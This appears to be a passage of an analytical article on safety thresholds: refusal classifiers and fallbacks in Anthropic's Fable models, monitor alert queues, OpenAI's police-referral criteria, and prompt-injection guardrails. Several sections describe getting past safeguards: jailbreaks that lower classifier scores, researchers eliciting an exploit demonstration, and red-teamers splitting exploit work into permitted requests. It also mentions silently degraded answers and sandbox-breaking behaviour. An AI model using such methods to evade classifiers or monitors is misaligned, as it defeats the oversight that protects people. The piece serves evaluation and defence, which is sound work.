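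The analyst can make this estimate without trying another threshold. At each visit where a user's score is near c, the analyst adds up that user's discounted outcomes from then on, and finds the difference between the totals for scores just above and just below c. The analyst then does the same for the user's blocks, and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in blocks. Earlier visits get more weight.

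In one of Ghosh and Wager's simulations with 12 periods, the immediate effect was 1 and the dynamic effect was about 3 with a discount factor of 0.8. The standard method measured the immediate effect correctly, but with 2,000 or more simulated cases its 95% intervals almost never contained the dynamic effect. The new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time but were around five times as wide, so an operator needs far more data to learn about long-run effects. In a second simulation of insulin doses for people with diabetes, a small change in the threshold had almost no immediate effect but a clear long-run one.

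Older methods needed less plausible assumptions. *Dynamic regression discontinuity* (2024) examines one such method, which researchers had used to study votes on school bonds in California. When long-term effects vary between districts, the method can estimate them only if, among other things, a district's decision to hold another vote later is unrelated to the outcomes under study. For a filter, that would mean that users who try again after a block are no different from those who give up.

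Ghosh and Wager drop that requirement but keep a form of policy invariance. They assume the threshold can affect what a user does next only through that user's past scores, blocks and outcomes. Their method can therefore account for someone who rewords a request after being blocked, but not for someone who reads on a forum that the filter has become stricter and never sends the request. To measure that response, the operator would need to randomise the threshold between groups that don't talk to each other.

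## Refusal thresholds in deployed AI models

Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable models several times between June and November 2026 and gave public reasons for most of the changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches, with most biology and chemistry requests going to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
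| July 1 | Fable 5 returns from a 19-day suspension with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding |
| August 7 | A retrained biology classifier lets through more health and educational questions | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches and may look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
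| November 9 | Fable 5.2 launches | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

Pogorelec (2026) reports the November figure in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, along with Anthropic's statement that the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones.

### Anthropic's reasons for a wide margin

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was no longer certain this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become much better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

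Intent is also hard to judge from a request. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Even a very good classifier would therefore give some harmful requests the same score as many harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that a wide margin protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into allowing something they should block. Suppose clearly harmful requests score 0.8 or more, and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the jailbreak works only for requests that would otherwise score below 0.7, which are probably harmless. With a threshold of 0.7, it also works for harmful requests that would otherwise score between 0.8 and 0.9. An evaluator who tested only ordinary prompts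 scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 would miss this benefit of the lower threshold. Real traffic would include some jailbreaks, but attackers might write different ones if the threshold moved.

The July change is harder to justify by its effect on individual requests. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5, after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable's classifier blocks a cybersecurity request. Blocking these requests would therefore have prevented almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false positives in coding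 and debugging.

The main benefit was probably that the government lifted the controls, which gave everyone access to the model again. Comparing requests near the threshold would not reveal that benefit.

### The critics' case

The essay *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that if every new model had Fable 5's launch safeguards, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. It also warns that heavy restrictions on biology could slow the discovery of new therapies. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

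The August update addresses only part of this criticism. It lets through questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and gives clinicians more help. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Any delay to new therapies would come mainly from passing these requests to the weaker model.

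Anthropic could reply that it can easily undo a wide margin but not a biological attack. The original biology filter was in use for only about six weeks, not counting the suspension. Being able to undo the margin is a good argument for starting with a low threshold and raising it as evidence comes in, but the argument gets weaker the longer the remaining restrictions last.

### What a fallback changes

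A user whose request falls back still gets an answer, so the intervention's effect is the difference between two models' answers. Let $U_F$ be the expected harm if a harmful user gets Fable's answer and $U_O$ the expected harm if the user gets the weaker model's. Let $B_F$ and $B_O$ be the value of each answer to a harmless user. Then

$$\tau(s) = p(s)(U_F - U_O) - (1 - p(s))(B_F - B_O)$$

This is the earlier formula for a request filter, with $H = U_F - U_O$ and $K = B_F - B_O$. Suppose a harmful user would do 100 units of harm with Fable's answer and 60 with the weaker model's, while a harmless user would gain 1 unit from Fable's answer and 0.9 from the weaker model's. Then $H$ is 40, $K$ is 0.1, and the break-even probability is about 0.25%. An outright refusal would prevent all 100 units of harm but lose the full 1 unit of benefit, so its break-even probability would be about 1%. A fallback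 can therefore justify a lower threshold than a refusal.

If both models answer a question equally well, H and K are both close to zero and it hardly matters which one replies. Many of the coursework questions in the critics' complaint are probably like this. The 85% reduction in fallbacks may therefore have helped users less than it seems to, because it doesn't measure how much each one hurt users.

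K also depends on whether users know about the intervention. Fable notifies them when a biology or cybersecurity request falls back. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had a restriction that could deliberately weaken answers without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the intervention gives attackers no cue to reword a request, but a harmless user may trust a poor answer instead of looking for a better one.

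Independent tests give a rough idea of the difference between a fallback and a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.6% when testers counted its refusals as failures. The safeguards must have intervened on more than a third of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable answered and 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The two models did different tasks, so the gap of about 5 points doesn't measure the effect of the fallback. To measure that effect, testers would have to give both models the tasks that triggered the safeguards.

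Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports both models' results on the same cybersecurity tests, with safeguards off. The Mythos 5.1 results show what Fable 5.1 could do without its extra safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: attempts that found at least a crash | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Open-source software: attempts that took full control of the program | 17 | 4 |
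| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 245 | 131 |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are equally good at finding vulnerabilities, so passing those requests to Opus 5 would prevent almost nothing. Mythos 5.1 is far better at turning a vulnerability into an attack, so falling back to Opus 5 could make a real difference there. The September change roughly follows this distinction. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block exploit development. They also block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code.

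These figures are only a guide. On most interfaces, cybersecurity requests fall back to the older Opus 4.8, so the real gaps may be wider. The tests also use hard tasks with a clear goal, while most requests near a threshold are probably more ordinary.

### Moving a threshold and improving a score

The August update moved the biology classifier's boundary so that more requests got through, and made the classifier better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The 85% figure reflects the combined effect of both changes.

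An ROC curve distinguishes a higher threshold from a better classifier. Raising the threshold moves the filter down and to the left along its existing curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. In an invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful biology requests follow bell curves with the same spread. The averages are two standard deviations apart under the old classifier and three apart under the new one.

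| Point on the ROC plot | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A: old classifier, launch threshold | 40% | 96.0% |
| B: old classifier, higher threshold | 6% | 67.2% |
| C: new classifier, threshold chosen to match A's recall | 10.5% | 96.0% |
| D: new classifier, higher threshold | 6% | 92.6% |

B and D both produce 85% fewer false positives than A, but B misses about a third of harmful requests, while D misses about 7%. Retraining alone (A to C) would cut false positives by 74% with no loss of recall. The rest of the reduction at D comes from raising the threshold.

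Suppose a million harmless biology requests arrive along with 1,000 harmful ones. Going from A to D gets Fable's answer for 340,000 more of the harmless requests and lets through 34 more of the harmful ones, which is worthwhile if H is less than about 10,000 times K. But 295,000 of those harmless requests would already get Fable's answer at C. Going from C to D adds only the other 45,000 and lets through all 34 of the extra harmful requests, so that step is worthwhile only if H is less than about 1,300 times K.

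If H were 5,000 times K, the whole update would gain 170,000 times K, but stopping at C would have gained 295,000 times K. An evaluator who compared only the filters before and after the update would call the update a success and miss that the threshold had gone too high.

Anthropic's August announcement reports how much fallbacks decreased but gives no figure for recall. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. This check makes a result like B unlikely but doesn't distinguish C from D.

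The September update also changed the definition of a false positive. In July, Anthropic had divided cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aimed to block the first two, and it blocked a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin. Once the company decided to allow source-code vulnerability discovery, blocks of those requests that had followed its policy became false positives. Some of the 60% reduction would have happened even if the classifier had become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

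### What the percentages count

The published percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Anthropic's August figure of 85% covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the biology safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 800 of 1,000 daily fallbacks were elementary questions and the other 200 were professional research, cutting the elementary ones by 85% would reduce the total by only 68%.

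The September announcement likewise describes the 60% as a reduction in both false positives and cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Both reductions could be 60% only if correct interventions also fell by 60%.

According to the system card, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign test prompts through the API and 0.34% on Anthropic's website. Anthropic ran these tests without the production classifiers, so they measure how often the model itself refuses, not how often the classifiers intervene.

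Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for an earlier system, about a hundredth of the 5% ceiling for Fable 5 at launch. But a session can contain many exchanges, and Fable's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system had the better threshold.

The earlier system and Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards both work in two stages. In Fable 5.1, a probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the flagged requests. Each stage has its own decision margin. Making the probe more sensitive changes the outcome only for newly flagged requests that the second stage would block, and making the second stage stricter can affect only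 requests that the probe has flagged.

### Measuring the newly answered requests

To find out whether the August update went too far, an evaluator could run the old and new classifiers over the same logged requests. The most useful requests to examine are those the old classifier blocked and the new one allows, especially those that score just below the new threshold or are close in subject to virology, toxicology and molecular design. The evaluator should also check for requests that only the new classifier blocks. The necessary logs probably existed, because at launch Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models.

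Three outcomes would matter most:

- how much better Fable's answer is than Opus 5's for a harmless user, as judged by clinicians, teachers or researchers who don't know which model wrote which
- whether Fable's answer contains usable help for a harmful user that Opus 5's does not, as judged by biosecurity experts
- what the user does next, including whether several harmless-looking requests add up to something dangerous

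A fallback makes the first two much easier to measure than a refusal does. The developer can generate both models' answers to the same request and have experts compare them without showing the extra answer to any user. The developer still won't know what the user would have done with each answer.

External tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards show why the last outcome matters. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model's help with exploits. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests for things Anthropic's policy allows, such as explanations and small utilities. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, all with help from a weaker model. An expert rating the requests one at a time might have approved all of them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results alone, so Fable's contribution may have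 been small.

The required sample size depends on how bad the harm could be. With the earlier break-even probability of 0.25%, an evaluator would need to check about 1,200 randomly chosen newly answered requests. If none were harmful, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the harmful share was below 0.25%. If H were 1,000 times larger, as it might be for a biological weapon, the evaluator would need about 1.2 million requests. Experts could realistically review the smaller sample but not the larger one.

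Anthropic's announcements don't report any of these outcomes for the newly answered requests. The announcements and the system card's description of the cybersecurity safeguards also don't estimate how much harm fallbacks near the threshold prevented. The critics give no estimate either, so neither side has shown where the threshold should be.

The system card does include some data on real traffic. Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked more of these than Opus 5's but far fewer than Fable 5's, which is good evidence that false positives fell between the two Fable versions. Fable 5.1's classifiers also caught essentially all of a separate set of harmful examples, so that test could not show how many harmful requests a slightly higher threshold would miss.

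### Different thresholds for different users

A developer can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes recently expanded programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Access programmes for verified users change the best threshold for people outside them. Suppose Fable receives 1,000 borderline virology requests, 995 from researchers and 5 from people planning harm, and the break-even probability is 1%. Only 0.5% of the requests are harmful, so Fable should answer them. If 800 of the researchers' requests move to Mythos, 5 of the remaining 200 (2.5%) are harmful, so a fallback becomes worthwhile. A good access programme can therefore justify a stricter public filter, which is hard on students and independent researchers who can't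 get verified.

Guard models can support several thresholds if their scores carry enough information. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that gives a continuous risk score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so each platform can choose how strict to be. The paper also reports that guards that do well at one level of strictness can do much worse at another. An operator who changes the threshold should therefore retest the guard at the new setting.

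### Benchmarks of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Several public tests measure excessive caution. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless but dangerous-sounding questions with similar unsafe ones. The lab lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a larger collection of about 80,000 prompts, and its published results use a sample of 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts per model.

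Harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous are closer to a filter's threshold than ordinary traffic is, which makes them useful for finding false positives. But they aren't a representative sample of ordinary traffic, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real users a filter would affect.

The scoring can also miss fallbacks. The lab's OR-Bench results come from a program that looks for standard refusal phrases. If a model passed every biology question to a weaker model that answered politely, this program would find no refusals.

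*FORTRESS*, a benchmark for national security and public safety risks, gives each model two scores out of 100, one for risk and one for over-refusal. Among older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 and 1.4. Reporting both scores is better than reporting one, since a model could get a perfect risk score by refusing everything. But the two scores give only one point on each model's ROC curve, not the curve's slope at that point.

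*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1. The index combines five tests, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS. Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It deliberately left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias, manipulation and ideological preference, and areas where context matters a lot, such as data privacy.

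This is a reasonable choice for comparing models, because a benchmark needs labels that people agree on, but it makes the index a poor measure of disputed thresholds. A model that answers every dual-use virology question could get the same score as one that answers none, if both refuse requests for weapons and answer simple biology questions. The index does test some difficult cases, because its harmless prompts are of the same type as its harmful ones, but only cases where the answer is clear to the people writing the labels.

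The index also gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones. If it were an ordinary average with twice as much weight on the former, a developer who tuned a filter for the highest score would choose the point where the slope of the ROC curve is 0.5. In the earlier service, where 0.23% of requests are harmful, that choice would treat answering a harmful request as about 860 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. As with the Youden index, this ratio depends on how rare harmful requests are.

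### A second check for borderline prompts

A system can write an answer to a borderline request and check it before the user sees it, instead of choosing between blocking and answering the request. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless.

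They compared a single threshold of 0.5 with a tiered gate. The gate blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For scores in between, Jev reviewed the model's answer and blocked it if the answer itself scored 0.5 or more.

| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single threshold of 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
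| Tiered gate | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Single threshold of 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

A single threshold of 0.765 refuses harmless prompts at the same rate as the tiered gate and lets through fewer harmful ones. The original comparison used a single threshold of 0.5, which made the tiered gate look like a good compromise, but it mixed the effect of the extra check with the effect of a different threshold. Anthropic's 85% figure similarly mixes the effect of a better classifier with the effect of a moved boundary.

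Without a filter, the language model answered 774 of the 970 prompts, and only 79 of these were borderline, scoring between 0.3 and 0.9. The second check affected only those 79, of which 36 were labelled harmful and 43 harmless. It blocked the answers to 7 of the harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of the harmless ones (14%). With numbers this small, the check may be no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. If only 1% of borderline requests in real traffic were harmful, the same rates would mean about 70 wrongful blocks for every correct one.

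Some of the unblocked answers may have been harmless even though the prompts were harmful. Jev scored the prompt "Where can I find people to shoot?" at 0.78 but the model's answer at 0.01. One of the researchers read 40 randomly chosen answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. Judging by prompt labels therefore overstates how much harm blocking prevents, especially with a small model that may be unable to give dangerous information.

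Cognetti and Krishnamachari also adjusted all three of the gate's thresholds together. With refusals of harmless prompts still at 4%, the share of harmful prompts answered fell to 3.9%, slightly better than the single threshold's 4.6%. However, they chose these settings using the same prompts on which they measured the result.

When they instead chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the single threshold and the tiered gate performed identically, and the gate's chosen settings never used the second check. The thresholds were chosen to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts, but they refused 14% in the test, which was only about four refusals over the limit because the test had about 100 harmless prompts.

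## Thresholds for monitor alerts and human review

A refusal takes effect as soon as a request's score crosses the threshold, but a monitor's alert has no effect until a person reads it and acts, perhaps by suspending an account, stopping an AI agent or calling the police. Reviewers can read only so many alerts in a day, so lowering a monitor's threshold may produce more alerts without more reviews.

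### More alerts than anyone can read

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 500 alerts a day. The current threshold produces 500 alerts, and 20 of them are real problems. A lower threshold would produce 1,000 alerts, including 24 real problems. The number of real problems the reviewers find would then depend on which 500 alerts they read.

| Threshold | Alerts read | Real problems found |
|---|---|---|
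| Present (500 alerts) | All 500 | 20 |
| Lower (1,000 alerts) | 500 at random | 12 |
| Lower (1,000 alerts) | The 500 with the highest scores | 20 |
| Lower (1,000 alerts) | All 1,000, after doubling the staff | 24 |

The monitor's recall rises by a fifth at the lower threshold, but reviewers who pick alerts at random find 40% fewer problems. Reading alerts in order of arrival is just as bad if arrival time is unrelated to the score, and it also delays the review of new alerts. The backlog grows by 500 alerts a day, so after ten days a new alert waits another ten to be read, by which time it may be useless as a warning of violence.

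Reviewers could instead skim all 1,000 alerts, spending half as long on each. They would have to notice at least 83% of the real problems to match the 20 they find now.

### The displaced alert

Let N be the number of alerts, R the number that reviewers can read, and ḡ the average gain from reading one. If there are at least as many alerts as reviewers can read, and they choose at random, the total gain is Rḡ. Adding one alert with a gain of g changes the total by

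$$R\left(\frac{N\bar g + g}{N+1} - \bar g\right) = \frac{R}{N+1}\,(g - \bar g)$$

Reviewers read the new alert with probability R/(N + 1). If they do, the company gains g but loses ḡ, because an average alert goes unread in its place. For any reading order, when reviewers have no spare time, an added alert that they read is worth its own yield minus the yield of the alert it displaces.

In the example, 4% of the original alerts are real problems, compared with 0.8% of the added ones. Reviewers who choose at random read about 250 added alerts a day in place of original ones, so they catch about 8 fewer real problems a day (250 × (4% − 0.8%)).

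This is the earlier marginal rule with a different λ. It now reflects what the reviewer would have found in the displaced alert, rather than the reviewer's wage, which the company pays anyway. If reviewers had time to spare, a new alert would displace nothing, and a 0.8% chance of a real problem might easily justify a few minutes' work.

When reviewers read alerts in order of score, lowering the threshold doesn't change what they read, because the added alerts go to the bottom of the list. The effective threshold is the score of the 500th alert, the last one they have time to read, and it changes from day to day. If a news event doubles the number of high-scoring conversations, reviewers will skip alerts they would have read the day before, even though nobody has changed a setting.

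Ranking by score alone also ignores how long each alert takes to review. If alerts take 30 minutes each and have a 4% chance of being real, a reviewer finds 0.08 problems an hour on average. If they take five minutes each and have a 2% chance, the reviewer finds 0.24. The five-minute alerts should come first unless the problems they reveal are much less serious.

Averages are also misleading for staffing decisions. If the threshold is already at the lower level and reviewers work in order of score, a new reviewer who reads an additional 100 alerts a day will find about 0.8 real problems. A manager who relied on the team's average of 4% would expect four.

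A full review queue also complicates regression discontinuity. The jump in outcomes at an alert threshold measures an alert's effect on the case that triggered it. It leaves out the loss when another alert goes unread as a result, so an operator who ignored that loss could lower the threshold too far.

### OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police

OpenAI's monitoring for violence applies several thresholds in sequence. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context. The staff can dismiss a flag, ban the account or escalate the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Lowering the automated threshold gives reviewers more to read, and lowering the referral threshold sends more cases to the police.

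In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*). Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company's leadership decided against it (Owen and Hayes, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, 2026). OpenAI banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the user killed two adults and six children at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

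OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's old and new referral criteria in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Under the revised, more flexible criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as there may be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

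That statement is hard to assess, because OpenAI made it when everyone knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with those of similar accounts and give them to reviewers who didn't know which was which. The number of other accounts the reviewers chose to report would also indicate how far the threshold had moved.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of February 26, so it had at least started before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company didn't answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. A new threshold affects old cases only if someone reviews them again, so if the changes took effect before the attack, rechecking recently banned accounts might have led to a report in time.

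### Arguments over a lower threshold

The main argument for reporting more is that even a small chance of preventing an attack may justify a report, because a missed attack is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit. A second argument, made by British Columbia's premier, David Eby, is that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. He called for a national minimum.

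Van Dort notes that US law lets a company disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to report threats. She proposes that companies send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. Companies could then use a low threshold for reporting, while the threshold for involving the police stayed high. But the tipline would need enough experts to read what it received, or the extra reports would displace more urgent ones.

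Canada's proposed Digital Safety Act has a weaker requirement. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). British Columbia's government told Global News that the bill falls short of the clear national threshold it had asked for. JURIST also reports that OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge user. The lawsuits give the company a financial reason to report more people, whether or not the extra reports help.

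Critics of a lower threshold raise three main concerns:

- **Privacy.** People tell chatbots things they would never post in public. The Logic, a Canadian news site, points out that regulating chatbots would involve much more intimate material than earlier online harms bills, which dealt mainly with social media. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposes using that kind of law to make companies report more private chats.
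- **Wrongful reports.** Police may visit someone who has broken no law, and Van Dort warns that a startled person's reaction can turn the visit into a dangerous confrontation. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".
- **People ceasing to seek help.** In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that suggested they were considering suicide, according to ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI's police referrals concern harm to others, but a frightened user may not know that. If one in a hundred stopped confiding in ChatGPT, that would be 12,000 people a week.

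The third concern is the hardest to measure because people who stay silent, like users deterred by a filter, leave no record. How much they lose depends on whether talking to ChatGPT was helping them. Silence could also make the monitor less useful, since the monitor can't detect a violent person who stops confiding in a chatbot.

### What one missed case can show

The Tumbler Ridge case proves that the old criteria could miss a future killer whom the automated system had already flagged. The failure with that account was therefore in the decision about reporting, not in detection. A lower automated threshold would not have helped, unless more flags had changed the reviewers' minds. (OpenAI did fail to detect a second account that the same person used, and found it only after the police released the name.)

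We can't tell from one case how many similar accounts belong to people who never hurt anyone, or how often a report prevents an attack. The request filter's formula, $\tau = pH - (1-p)K$, shows why both matter. Here $p$ is the share of similar unreported users who would go on to attack, and $K$ is the harm of reporting someone who would not. $H$ equals $qD$, where $D$ is the harm of an attack and $q$ is the chance that a report prevents it.

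Suppose D is 10,000 units, K is 1 unit, and exactly one user in the group would attack. The table gives the total gain from reporting the whole group.

| Similar unreported users | Share who would attack | Gain if a report works half the time | Gain if it works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | +4,901 | +401 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | +4,001 | −499 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −4,999 | −9,499 |

The same missed attack is consistent with every row. Each report may also be less likely to work in the lower rows, because police can't investigate 10,000 reports as carefully as 100. Investigating referrals can also take police time away from other work.

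OpenAI could find out which row is closest by applying its new criteria to old cases and counting how many more it would report. But one attack is still too few to measure a rate. With 10,000 similar users, the 95% interval for the share who attack would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The true share is probably nearer the low end than this interval suggests, because people chose to study this group only after one of its members had killed someone.

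The evidence on whether a report would have prevented this attack is mixed. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had detained the shooter for assessment more than once. They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. Police had never seized the main weapons believed to have been used in the attack.

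A report might therefore have told the police little they didn't know. But descriptions of gun violence from someone with that history might have persuaded them to search the home again. Canadian law lets officers seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think someone is a danger. To prevent the attack, a search in June 2025 would still have had to find the right weapons or keep the shooter from getting others for almost eight months. Eby believes the attack "could have been prevented". In March 2026 the chief coroner ordered an inquest, which may clarify what the police could have done.

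### Published counts of referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give an earlier figure for comparison, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or the number of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

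By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, a few hundred times as many per quarter. The law requires companies to report child exploitation material once they know about it. A reviewer who finds such material doesn't have to predict what the user will do next, as a reviewer considering a referral for violence must.

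Two referrals have known outcomes. In one, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), summarising a USA Today story, says that OpenAI reported him to the FBI and that local police learned he had been harassing her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. The referral may well have saved her life, but it is weak evidence for the new criteria because he had named a target and a deadline, which would probably have met the old criteria too.

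The other case, which OpenAI cites as evidence that its referrals work, is less clear. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he is innocent, K was far higher than it would be for a brief police visit. The dates imply he was arrested around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200 or so made from July to September.

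Even a complete list of outcomes would give only an average over all referrals. To judge the new criteria, OpenAI would need to report separately on the referrals that the old criteria would have excluded. It would also need to follow up a sample of the cases it decided not to refer.

### Agent actions that no threshold separates

Moving a threshold helps only if the score distinguishes good cases from bad ones, and some scores for AI agents do this poorly. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads while working. Some of these defences measure influence, meaning how much a proposed action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text, and treat heavy reliance on outside text as a sign of an attack.

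Legitimate tasks often rely on outside text too. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look it up. Ahad and colleagues built 24 test cases in which they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a tool's reply, without changing the action itself. They computed influence scores with two language models, Llama and Gemma. With both models, the move made all 24 authorised actions look more like attacks. On average, this harmless change shifted the score further than replacing the action with one the user hadn't authorised, such as paying someone else.

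They then tried every possible threshold. These are the results at two of them for each model.

| Model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no false positives | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Llama, threshold of zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Gemma, no false positives | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Gemma, threshold of zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |

No threshold cleanly separated the two kinds of action. With Llama, moving from the first threshold to the second adds 54 flags, of which 24 (44%) are correct. Random picks from the actions not yet flagged would be correct 43% of the time. The score is therefore hardly better than chance beyond the most suspicious actions, and sending reviewers more of its alerts would mostly waste their time.

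These were constructed cases, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. They also had to reconstruct the scoring method from its published description. The percentages therefore don't predict how often such a guardrail would fail in use, but they are good evidence that adjusting its threshold wouldn't fix it, because the guardrail needs information about what the user authorised.

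Adding a second check may not solve the problem. AttriGuard, another defence in the study, automatically passes some actions and sends most of the others to a closer review. That review blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it received and 66% of the authorised ones, but only 101 of 240 unauthorised actions reached it, compared with 169 of 240 authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of unauthorised actions and 47% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Human reviewers would have the same difficulty if a monitor sent them the wrong cases.

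Ahad and colleagues also ran agents on complete tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's instructions. AttriGuard reduced the share of runs that ended in the unauthorised outcome from 24% to 3%. It blocked unauthorised actions 13 times, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked authorised actions nine times, and the agent did not do what the user had asked after any of these false positives.

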